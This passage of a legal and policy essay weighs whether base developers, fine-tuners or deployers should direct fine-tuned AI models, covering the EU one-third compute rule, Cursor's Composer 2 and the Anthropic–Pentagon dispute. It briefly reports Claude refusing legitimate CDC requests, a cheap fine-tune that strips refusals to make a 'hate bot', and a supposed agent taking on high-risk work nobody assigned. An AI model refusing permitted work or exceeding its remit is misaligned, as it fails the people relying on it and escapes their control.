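Publishing the Spec may give people outside OpenAI some reason to accept its authority. OpenAI argues that a public text lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a decision, and criticise the decision. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and the proposed rules, and some of their views led to changes. This is much better than secret rules, but people inside the company still approve the final text. A clinic that objects to a root-level rule can complain or find another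 supplier, but it has no vote.

### The same order in open-weight models

With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave up most of the means of enforcing such a hierarchy. It said the models were designed for teams that want to run and customise them on their own infrastructure or with hosting providers, so retraining is an intended use. The models give the system message the highest priority, but whoever runs a downloaded copy can write that message, and OpenAI has no higher level from which to override it. OpenAI's own rules remain in the model only as trained behaviour, and experiments are needed to determine how well they survive retraining.

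OpenAI has other ways to control a model it hosts. It describes the model's behaviour as one layer of protection among several, including monitoring and enforcing its usage policies. OpenAI can't monitor a copy on a clinic's own computer. As Cornelißen describes it, the Spec covers GPT models in ChatGPT and in the service OpenAI sells to developers, and OpenAI operates the model in both. The current version of the Spec also tells models not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown, but whoever runs a downloaded copy is responsible for doing all three.

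OpenAI also does not seem to claim a continuing right to command the retrained versions, since its model card leaves other organisations to make their own safety decisions. It put the February 2025 version of the Spec in the public domain and invited others to adapt it, so a fine-tuner could copy the Spec's entire order of authority and put its own name at the top.

A base developer that wants to stay in charge of a specialised model can host it. In November 2026, Releasebot recorded that OpenAI had begun offering healthcare configurations of its hosted models, which can search a medical index and cite the evidence they find. A clinic that uses one gets a medical assistant that OpenAI can still correct or withdraw.

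### Keeping control by licence

A company that releases its weights and still wants a say in their use has to rely mainly on a licence. Meta has done this with Llama, its family of open-weight models. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote several of Meta's terms. The Llama 2 policy bars users from promoting violence, impersonating people without consent, or engaging in the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of a profession, including medicine. The Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who builds a new model on Llama to start its name with "Llama", which makes the new model easier to trace. When a US government agency asked whether open models could undermine fairness and safety in areas such as healthcare, Meta pointed to its ban on certain high-risk uses.

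Under the Llama 3 licence, Meta owns Llama and any derivatives made by or for Meta, but a fine-tuner owns the modifications it makes. The two parties have therefore agreed in advance who owns the product, and the agreement favours the fine-tuner. This is the opposite of a retention-of-title clause, which a resin supplier, for example, might use to claim ownership of chipboard made with its resin.

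Meta tries to restrict what people do with derived models without claiming to own all of them. Its authority, if it has any, comes from the conditions it attached to its permission. It does not have to show that its contribution is the main one, but the conditions do have to bind somebody.

### Whether there is anything to license

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that base developers own their models' weights. They ask whether I can stop you from using something in ways I dislike if you got it from me but I don't own it. A dictionary's publisher can't control what readers do with the words they learn from it, and weights may be more like those words than like land or cars, which people tend to have in mind when they assume that I can.

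Under American copyright law, a work needs a human author, and the Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over it. A base developer's engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. The Copyright Office compares people who prompt an image generator to clients who instruct a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison could apply equally to engineers who train a model. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are roughly a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

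A developer might reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read it. But object code is a mechanical translation of a program that somebody wrote, and nobody writes the weights. A developer might also argue that the weights are a compilation of the training data, but AI companies mostly don't own that data, and selecting whatever one can scrape from the internet takes little creativity. The argument would also be awkward for them in court, because authors who sue AI companies argue that the models contain copies of their work. Copyright probably does protect some of the software that runs the model, but users can replace that software.

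If this is right, the usual way of enforcing an open-source licence fails. Normally, someone who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy the work, and any further copying infringes the copyright. But if nobody needs permission to copy the weights, the developer can't stop the copying by withdrawing it.

One reply is that a contract doesn't require a copyright. People who download Llama from its official source have to click to accept the terms, and American courts generally enforce such agreements. Henderson and Lemley accept this but point out that federal copyright law can override, or "preempt", a contract claim that would create something like a copyright where none exists.

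Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, and many other courts have followed it. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. The website didn't own the songs, and the court held that it was trying to enforce a right to control copying, which belongs to copyright law. A trial judge went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), reasoning that X's terms against collecting its users' public posts would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had made.

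A ban on using a model to train competitors looks a lot like copyright and may also break competition law. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on unauthorised professional advice has a better chance of being upheld, because a court may view it as protecting public safety. The base developer's legal position is therefore probably stronger when its rule protects other people than when it protects its own market. Rules that protect other people are also roughly the ones that others have most reason to accept.

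Even a valid contract binds only those who agreed to it. People regularly upload copies of open-weight models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads one of these copies may never have agreed to the developer's terms. Meta sent takedown requests to unofficial sites that hosted Llama in 2023, but eventually gave up as copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its terms. They suspect that some companies fear a win would set a strong precedent that could be used against them, because AI companies have collected huge amounts of data from other people's websites, possibly in breach of those websites' terms.

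By contrast, a company that hosts its model can close a developer's account, as OpenAI did to one whose chatbot imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to ban. But lawmakers may not want to do this, since a California law that Henderson and Lemley cite instead requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. The doubts about copyright are predictions about American law, and a court could disagree. Still, a base developer would be unwise to rest its whole claim to authority on an untested licence.

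### The clinic

Suppose A had hosted its model instead of releasing it. Under an order of authority like OpenAI's, A could have made its refusal to discuss doses a hard rule, and neither B nor C could have overridden it by instruction. If the model had followed the rule, the patient would not have received the wrong dose, but the nurses would have had no dosing assistant. A could instead have made the refusal a default, which C could have lifted for staff.

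But A released the weights. On an argument like Fagan's, A might still claim to own B's derived model, because B made it from A's. A might prefer to lose that argument, though, because winning would make it the owner of the model that harmed the patient, and if courts applied strict liability, A would have to pay even if it had been careful.

A's licence lets others retrain the model. If the licence has no terms about medical use, A has little reason to object when someone trains away a habit that A taught the model. A developer that expected everyone to obey a rule would be unlikely to give others permission to remove it.

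A is in a better position if its licence bans the unlicensed practice of medicine, as the Llama 2 policy does, but the ban would support C's staff-only instruction rather than A's blanket refusal. A nurse who checks a dose with the model is not practising medicine without a licence, though a terminal that gives a dose to a patient with no professional present comes much closer. If B had accepted the terms, A could sue it for breach of contract, and a court might well regard the ban as a safety rule. A would probably have no such claim against C, which bought its copy from B and may never have seen A's licence.

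So A can reasonably insist on conditions it stated openly when it released the model, especially those that protect people like the patient, who had no say in these arrangements. It has a much weaker claim to decide everything else, because it chose to let other firms decide.

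## The case for the fine-tuner

A fine-tuner can appeal to specification, the doctrine that someone who makes a new thing from another's materials can own it, as a winemaker can own wine made from another's grapes. Firm A released a general language model that refused to discuss drug doses, and Firm B turned it into a dosing assistant. The assistant had no previous owner because it hadn't existed before. B decided what it was for, chose the examples, and judged when it was good enough to sell. On this argument, B made the derived model, so B should direct it and answer for it.

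B is in a stronger position than the winemaker, because A still has its model unchanged and can carry on with its plans. Waghorn's argument from people's projects therefore fits B well. Letting A give orders to the dosing assistant would disrupt B's project without rescuing any of A's. A might reply that its project was to keep every descendant of its model away from dosing, but A's licence suggests otherwise.

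B is also in the best position to know what the retraining changed. A had the model only before the retraining and Clinic C only after it, but B had both versions and could have asked each the same thousand questions.

It is difficult to decide what counts as new. Almost any fine-tuner can point to something its model does that the original didn't, but teaching a model to answer in rhyme hardly earns a company the right to direct everything the model does. Courts left this to judgement. The European Union has tried to set a numerical threshold, because its regulators need to know which companies must submit documentation.

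### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. A provider of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

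The Act doesn't specify when retraining a model makes someone a provider, though two of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, come close. Recital 97 says that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Recital 109 adds that, after a modification, a provider's duties should cover only that modification. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, provide the missing rule.

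Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission drew on the EU's handbook on product rules, which allows a product to count as new after an overhaul that alters its original performance, purpose or type. This is close to the novelty test in the old cases.

The Commission also added an indicator meant to be easy for companies to check. A modifier has probably made a significant change if the modifier's training used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than $10^{25}$ of them.

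The threshold is a fraction because bigger models cost more to change. For many language models, training compute is roughly

$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Someone who retrains all the weights of an existing model leaves $P$ as it was, so

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}.$$

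For this kind of training, the rule depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much text as the original developer. One model in the Commission's worked examples has 1.54 billion weights and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 6 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A fine-tuner with 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use 1 million tokens, about one six-millionth of that amount.

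Base developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. If a modifier can't know or estimate the figure, the European Commission sets the threshold for becoming a provider at a third of a fixed amount instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. Oddly, if a base developer used $10^{26}$ FLOP without disclosing the figure, a modifier who knew it could use ten times as much compute as one who didn't before becoming a provider.

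A modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties in most cases. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data used for those changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk as any other provider would. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification.

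These rules apply only when somebody other than the provider does the work. A provider's own changes after the main pretraining run count as further development of the same model, however much compute they use. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes preliminary Commission guidelines under which a provider's own changes could produce a distinct model once they used about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Under the final version, OpenAI could triple a model's training compute without creating a new model, but an outsider could create one by adding 40 per cent. This makes little sense as a theory of when a model is new, but more sense as a way to ensure that whoever did the training documents it.

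The parties can also affect the answer by contract. If a fine-tuner works on the provider's behalf, the work counts as the provider's own, much as German suppliers use contracts to have a factory process goods on their behalf. The European Commission judges "under whose authority a model is trained" case by case, considering contracts among other factors. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, control of the weights, which the developer usually has, may be an important factor.

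The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading. In the spring of 2026, its published answers to common questions still included the one-third rule and both fallback figures, with a warning that the approach might change as technology did. Lawmakers have since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, but the one-third rule is in the guidelines, and the Commission doesn't seem to have revised it.

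Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to punish providers that ignore it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission probably won't start with fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a regulator that has mostly held technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers only if those talks fail.

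### Composer 2

The European Commission expected companies that modify AI models to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Within a year, Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, became a good candidate. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a programming model it had made from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor didn't mention Kimi K2.5 at the launch.

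Users soon found references to Kimi and asked about them. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor confirmed the origin, and its vice-president Lee Robinson said Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute and Cursor's own training for the rest. deepakness recalls in *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* that Robinson at first didn't name Kimi in the main post, and that several posts from Moonshot's side disappeared, which led people to speculate that Cursor had paid for permission after being caught.

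Moonshot's public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is friendlier. The company congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to have provided the foundation, and added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains what Cursor did to it. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for any given token. Cursor picked it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run.

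Cursor trained the model in two stages. It first continued the pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of about 32,000 tokens, followed by a shorter phase with passages of up to 256,000 and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming problems in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools that customers would give it, and training favoured the kinds of attempt that scored well. Cursor rewarded working code, good style and clear communication. It penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and not finishing it, as well as long deliberation on easy tasks. Moonshot had no part in these decisions about how the model should treat its users.

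On CursorBench, Cursor's private test drawn from its own engineers' work, Composer 2 scored 61.3 per cent and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the scores were 61.7 and 47.3 when Cursor ran both. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi 65.1. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi on that test was 73.0, which would leave almost no gap. The improvement is therefore largest on the work that Cursor trained for, and on a test that Cursor wrote. This is what one would expect if Cursor specialised the model for that work rather than making it cleverer in every respect.

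Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a short permissive licence common in open-source software. The modification requires a company to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it, if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) treats Cursor's obligations under this clause as an open question. Cursor very probably exceeded the revenue threshold, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April SpaceX obtained the right to buy the company for $60 billion. If the commercial partnership replaced the public licence, Cursor may not have had to display the name. If it didn't, Cursor seems to have breached the licence by not naming Kimi K2.5 at the launch.

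### Comparing Cursor's work with Moonshot's

If a quarter of the compute went into the base model and three quarters came from Cursor, Cursor's modification used three times the original compute. That would be nine times the EU threshold, which is one third of the original compute.

Robinson's figure is a round number from an interested party, but it would have to be very wrong to put Cursor below the threshold, since Moonshot would need to have supplied more than three quarters of the total compute. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor supplied 85 per cent of the compute for the next version, Composer 2.5, which it built on the same base and released in May. That is about 5.7 times the original compute and 17 times the threshold.

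To decide whether a derived model has systemic risk, the Commission adds the compute used to produce the original weights to the compute the modifier used. Composer 2's total would be four times Kimi K2.5's. If Moonshot used more than $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, Composer 2 would exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP, the limit above which a model is presumed to have systemic risk. Cursor would then have the heavier duties, even though Kimi K2.5 itself might never have triggered them.

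All this assumes that Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. The European Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, however much compute they took. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, report that a preliminary version of the guidelines also gave coding as an example of a narrow task, though the final version doesn't. They disagree with the example because a model that writes code can write it for medical devices, trading systems and cars, and its mistakes spread to everything people build with it. If a court still regarded Composer 2 as narrow, Cursor would have no duties as a model provider. Specialising a model more thoroughly therefore strengthens a fine-tuner's claim to have made something new, but weakens the case for regulating it under these rules.

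A market-value test, like the one Cooley applied to the barrel hoops, also favours Cursor but gives no usable number. Moonshot gave its weights away, so the ratio of Cursor's price to Moonshot's is infinite. The $60 billion would also buy an editor, its customers and a research team, so it isn't the price of the model alone. And a price of zero doesn't mean Kimi was worth nothing to Cursor. A better measure would be how much worse Composer 2 would have been with the next-best base model. Cursor had other open-weight models to choose from, so the loss might have been modest, but nobody outside the company can estimate it. Cursor is now training models from scratch, which suggests that it can replace Moonshot's model by spending enough.

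The simplest argument for Cursor's authority is that Moonshot consented. Moonshot's licence lets anyone modify the model and requires large companies to credit it, and Moonshot says it authorised this use. Moonshot never asked for a say in what Composer 2 would do. Even if Cursor broke the naming clause, Moonshot's complaint would be that Cursor hid where the model came from. A court could order Cursor to display the name, or to pay, without giving Moonshot any control over the model.

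EU policy also supports the fine-tuner's claim. The Commission accepts a licence as free and open-source only if it lets people modify the model and distribute the result, even on proprietary terms. A licensor may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, provided the ban is proportionate and doesn't single out particular users.

So the three tests give the same result for Composer 2, and Cursor has a very good claim to direct it. The results match because Cursor did an unusual amount of work. Most fine-tuners do far less, and the tests give conflicting results for them.

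### Cheap changes that alter risk

Compute measures how much work a modifier did, but a dangerous change may take very little work. For example, a fine-tuner can remove a model's refusals without teaching it much.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech from the forum 4chan. They argue that if the law bound only original providers, nobody would have to assess the resulting "hate bot", because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and a chatbot doesn't count as a high-risk system under the Act merely because it is hateful. They conclude that at least some fine-tuners must become providers. But a strict compute threshold would leave the same gap, since teaching a model to be abusive takes almost no compute compared with pretraining it.

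Lawyers at Orrick read the guidelines differently. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), they infer that the original provider remains responsible for modifications below the threshold, even those it had no part in. On that reading, someone is always responsible for the model. But the original provider may not know that the fine-tuner exists, in which case it can hardly document the fine-tuning, let alone check it.

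Another problem arises when several firms modify a model in turn. If three firms each added training worth 30 per cent of the original compute, they would together nearly double the total, but no single firm would have added a third.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a paper by compliance professionals, makes this point while criticizing the rule. It objects that downstream companies often can't measure the original compute and that modifications that use little compute may escape the rule. It adds that the Commission's AI Office acknowledged the rule's limits during its consultation. But the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so a regulator could treat a fine-tuner as a provider after a modification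 that used little compute but changed the model drastically.

That reading of the guidelines is right, but the European Commission has made the position less clear. In a separate set of answers, it said that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and promised that most fine-tuning would not bring provider duties. A small company could reasonably read this as a safe harbour. Endal and colleagues suggest that a cautious company should document every modification anyway, while a more pragmatic one could assume it has no provider duties unless it crosses the threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour or risks.

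A better defence of the compute threshold is that companies can apply it. Before it starts, a fine-tuner knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it may not know how dangerous the result will be until long afterwards. There are also well over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. If each of their makers had to commission a risk assessment, many hobbyists would give up and the regulator would never read the results. These are good reasons to have a threshold, but not to rely on it alone.

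Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but add a second test, in which the modifier checks whether the change introduces a new risk or makes an existing one worse. They borrow a method from engineering, in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and ranks them by severity, frequency, and how easily somebody would notice the failure in time. Small firms would get simpler procedures but remain liable for harm. Hacker and Holweg also want the same standard to apply to EU product liability, so that a company that substantially modified a model would count as its manufacturer.

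This would catch the hate bot. But the fine-tuner would be the first to judge the risk, and it has an interest in finding none. Hacker and Holweg themselves expect companies to arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers. A regulator would have to argue about a risk ranking, whereas it could check a compute figure against a data centre bill. Even so, requiring the fine-tuner to write down what might go wrong would create a record that an injured person could use.

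### Firm B's claim over the clinic's model

Suppose that B trained on 100,000 pairs of dosing questions and answers, each 500 tokens long, for a total of 50 million tokens, and that A had trained its model on 18 trillion. B would have needed about 120,000 times as much text to reach the EU threshold, so by a compute test it made almost none of the model.

The market-value test favours B, which made nearly everything that clinics pay for. The consent test also favours B, because A's licence allowed retraining, unless the licence set a condition on medical use. The compute test would be hard to defend here, because a patient who receives a wrong dose has no reason to care how many operations B's computers performed, and what B changed is what made the model dangerous in a consulting room.

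B's legal position may depend on how it packaged the product, even though the packaging would not change the weights or the dose. In one scenario in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that sells an AI system under its own brand after modest fine-tuning is the provider of that system but takes on no duties for the underlying model. Orrick sees an exception where a company puts the modified model itself on the market under its own name, which would make that company the model's provider. B would resemble the company in CMS's scenario if it sold C a finished assistant, but would come closer to Orrick's exception if it sold a file of weights called "B-Med".

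B's claim to direct the model is strongest over behaviour that B deliberately changed. B decided that the model should discuss doses, so B should have to justify that decision, and A can't insist on the old refusal. B's claim is weaker over behaviour it inherited, such as the model's tendency to follow a system prompt. Testing may help to separate the two kinds of behaviour, which nobody can do by looking at the weights. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can run the harmful request through both versions. If the base model behaves properly, they think it reasonable to blame the customisation.

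The comparison would be misleading in this case. A's model would pass the test by refusing the patient's question, but the refusal might hide a wrong figure learned in pretraining. Investigators would have to get past the refusal in some other way to find out what A's model would have answered. B may not have been able to look up the answer either. The Act exempts A from giving technical documentation to companies that build on the model if A released it under a free and open-source licence and it poses no systemic risk.

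B should still bear much of the responsibility. It removed a safeguard, and it could have tested the doses before selling the model to people who would rely on them. If it didn't, it can't excuse itself on the grounds that the error was already in A's weights. It can also produce a corrected version, probably within days. But the clinic runs its own copy, which will keep giving the old answers until C replaces it.

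## The case for the deployer

A clinic that installs a medical assistant decides what the assistant is for, who may use it and in which rooms. It knows that patients sometimes sit alone beside a terminal. If something goes wrong, a patient complains to the clinic, which may be the only company in the chain she has heard of. On these grounds, a deployer can argue that it should have authority over the model. Firm A taught its model to refuse dosing questions from everyone who might download it, and Firm B retrained the model for clinics in general, so neither could fit a rule to Clinic C's consulting rooms.

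Deployers also combine products from several suppliers, and often nobody else sees those products working together. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital with AI systems from four vendors. One system scores each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward monitor uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The scoring system's vendor then releases an update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The monitor may still get worse, because its maker tested it with the old scores. The hospital is probably in the best position to notice the problem.

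A base developer's general rules can also be a poor fit for a specialist. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government and its suppliers to fix the problem. The agency knew better than Anthropic which requests its work required. But the agency got the problem fixed by asking, so the episode doesn't show that a deployer needs the power to overrule its supplier.

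### Purchase, licence or possession

The old property doctrines don't help the deployer much. Accession and specification favour owners and makers, not people who use a thing well. A tenant who bakes good bread in a rented oven doesn't come to own the oven. Similarly, a deployer can fairly claim to have made the system around the model, but any right to direct the model itself has to come from a purchase, a licence or possession.

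Purchase is the best of these. If you buy a hammer, you can hit whatever you like with it, within the law, and the manufacturer has no say. But software companies usually sell permission to use a copy, with conditions attached, and in principle B can't sell C more rights than B has. (If Henderson and Lemley are right to doubt that anyone holds a copyright in weights, C may need less permission than its suppliers suppose.)

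A deployer that uses a hosted model has only a licence, so it can direct the model only within the supplier's terms.

C also possesses its copy, since the copy runs on C's machines. Courts generally protect a possessor against everyone except a person with a better right. That would help C against a stranger who took the file, but it wouldn't settle a dispute with B. In practice, possession also lets C decide what its copy does, though a thief could do the same with a stolen copy.

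### Models that nobody can trace

Fagan gives possession a larger role when nobody can tell who owns an AI system. His examples include an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of its owners disappears, the software can keep running without them. Fagan would generally give such a system to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it. If capturing the system cost more than it was worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

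Fagan adapts this rule from the Roman jurist Gaius, who held that a thing belonging to nobody goes to the first taker. Fagan applies it to things that can't be traced to anybody, but an untraceable system may still have an owner, who could reasonably feel robbed. Because his argument is about efficiency, he can accept that outcome more easily than someone who thinks the first taker deserves the system.

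Few deployers could use this argument, because most know where they got their model. The argument also fits a single running system better than a file that anyone can copy. Whoever captures the newsletter can stop others from running it. But if a thousand companies download the same orphaned weights, each is at most the first taker of its own copy, and none gains authority over the others.

Fagan thinks accession works better for untraceable software on a server that only one party uses, and the software would presumably go to that party. So if a model of unknown origin were found on C's own computer, C could claim it under the doctrine that usually helps base developers.

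### When a deployer becomes a provider

EU law is closer to the deployer's argument because it attaches legal duties to the choice of purpose. The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A deployer normally has much lighter duties.

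Under Article 25, a deployer or another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate with the new provider and share information, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

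CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The one-third rule for modified models wouldn't apply to the company, because it hasn't changed any weights. But it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it chose to use the chat system for hiring.

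Suppose the company instead gives all its employees the chat system as a general assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether the company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. An AI agent with access to the company's files could raise a harder problem by starting high-risk work that nobody had assigned to it, because Article 25 is written for cases where somebody chose the purpose.

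It can also be unclear whether a modification is substantial. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer has probably modified it substantially if it starts using the tool for promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The answer is less obvious if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided. The vendor can let customers change more without becoming providers by covering a wide range of uses and settings in its original assessment.

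Companies don't have to comply with the high-risk requirements yet, because lawmakers agreed in the AI Omnibus to postpone them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. In June 2026, the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how companies in the supply chain should share responsibility.

Article 25 supports the deployer's view that choosing the purpose matters, even if somebody else did all the training. But the article imposes duties and doesn't grant permissions. If the chat system's licence forbids use in hiring, the recruiting company is still bound by that term after it becomes a provider.

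### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused to accept such terms as a deployer. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic supplied dedicated versions for national security work. Its terms for the Department allowed some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025, the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

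Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that the company had based the limits on what it knew about its models' behaviour and failures, and wasn't second-guessing military expertise. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law hadn't been written to address. He offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

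Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the Northern District of California, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Department's other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

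Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to make the Department obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the Department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

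Hegseth argued publicly that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. This adds a democratic argument to the usual case for the deployer, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. The case is also practical, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, stresses the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

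One reply is that "lawful" restrains a defence department less than it does a clinic. A clinic must follow laws that other people write and interpret, whereas a defence department's own lawyers often decide, sometimes in secret, what the law allows it to do. The Department could also buy from another supplier, as Hegseth pointed out.

Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons largely by appealing to its knowledge of the model, which a base developer can reasonably claim to have. The Department could reply that it tests each model itself before using it. The limit on surveillance depended more on a view about what the law should protect. Anthropic had no special authority on that question, but the people under surveillance would have had no say in the contract.

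### Two designations, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system.

A Department memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the evidence before Judge Lin was that Anthropic couldn't view the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Department had it. To update Claude, Anthropic had to supply a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers would test first. The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

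Judge Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, after the designation, the Department's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she accepted that the Department was free to choose its AI supplier.

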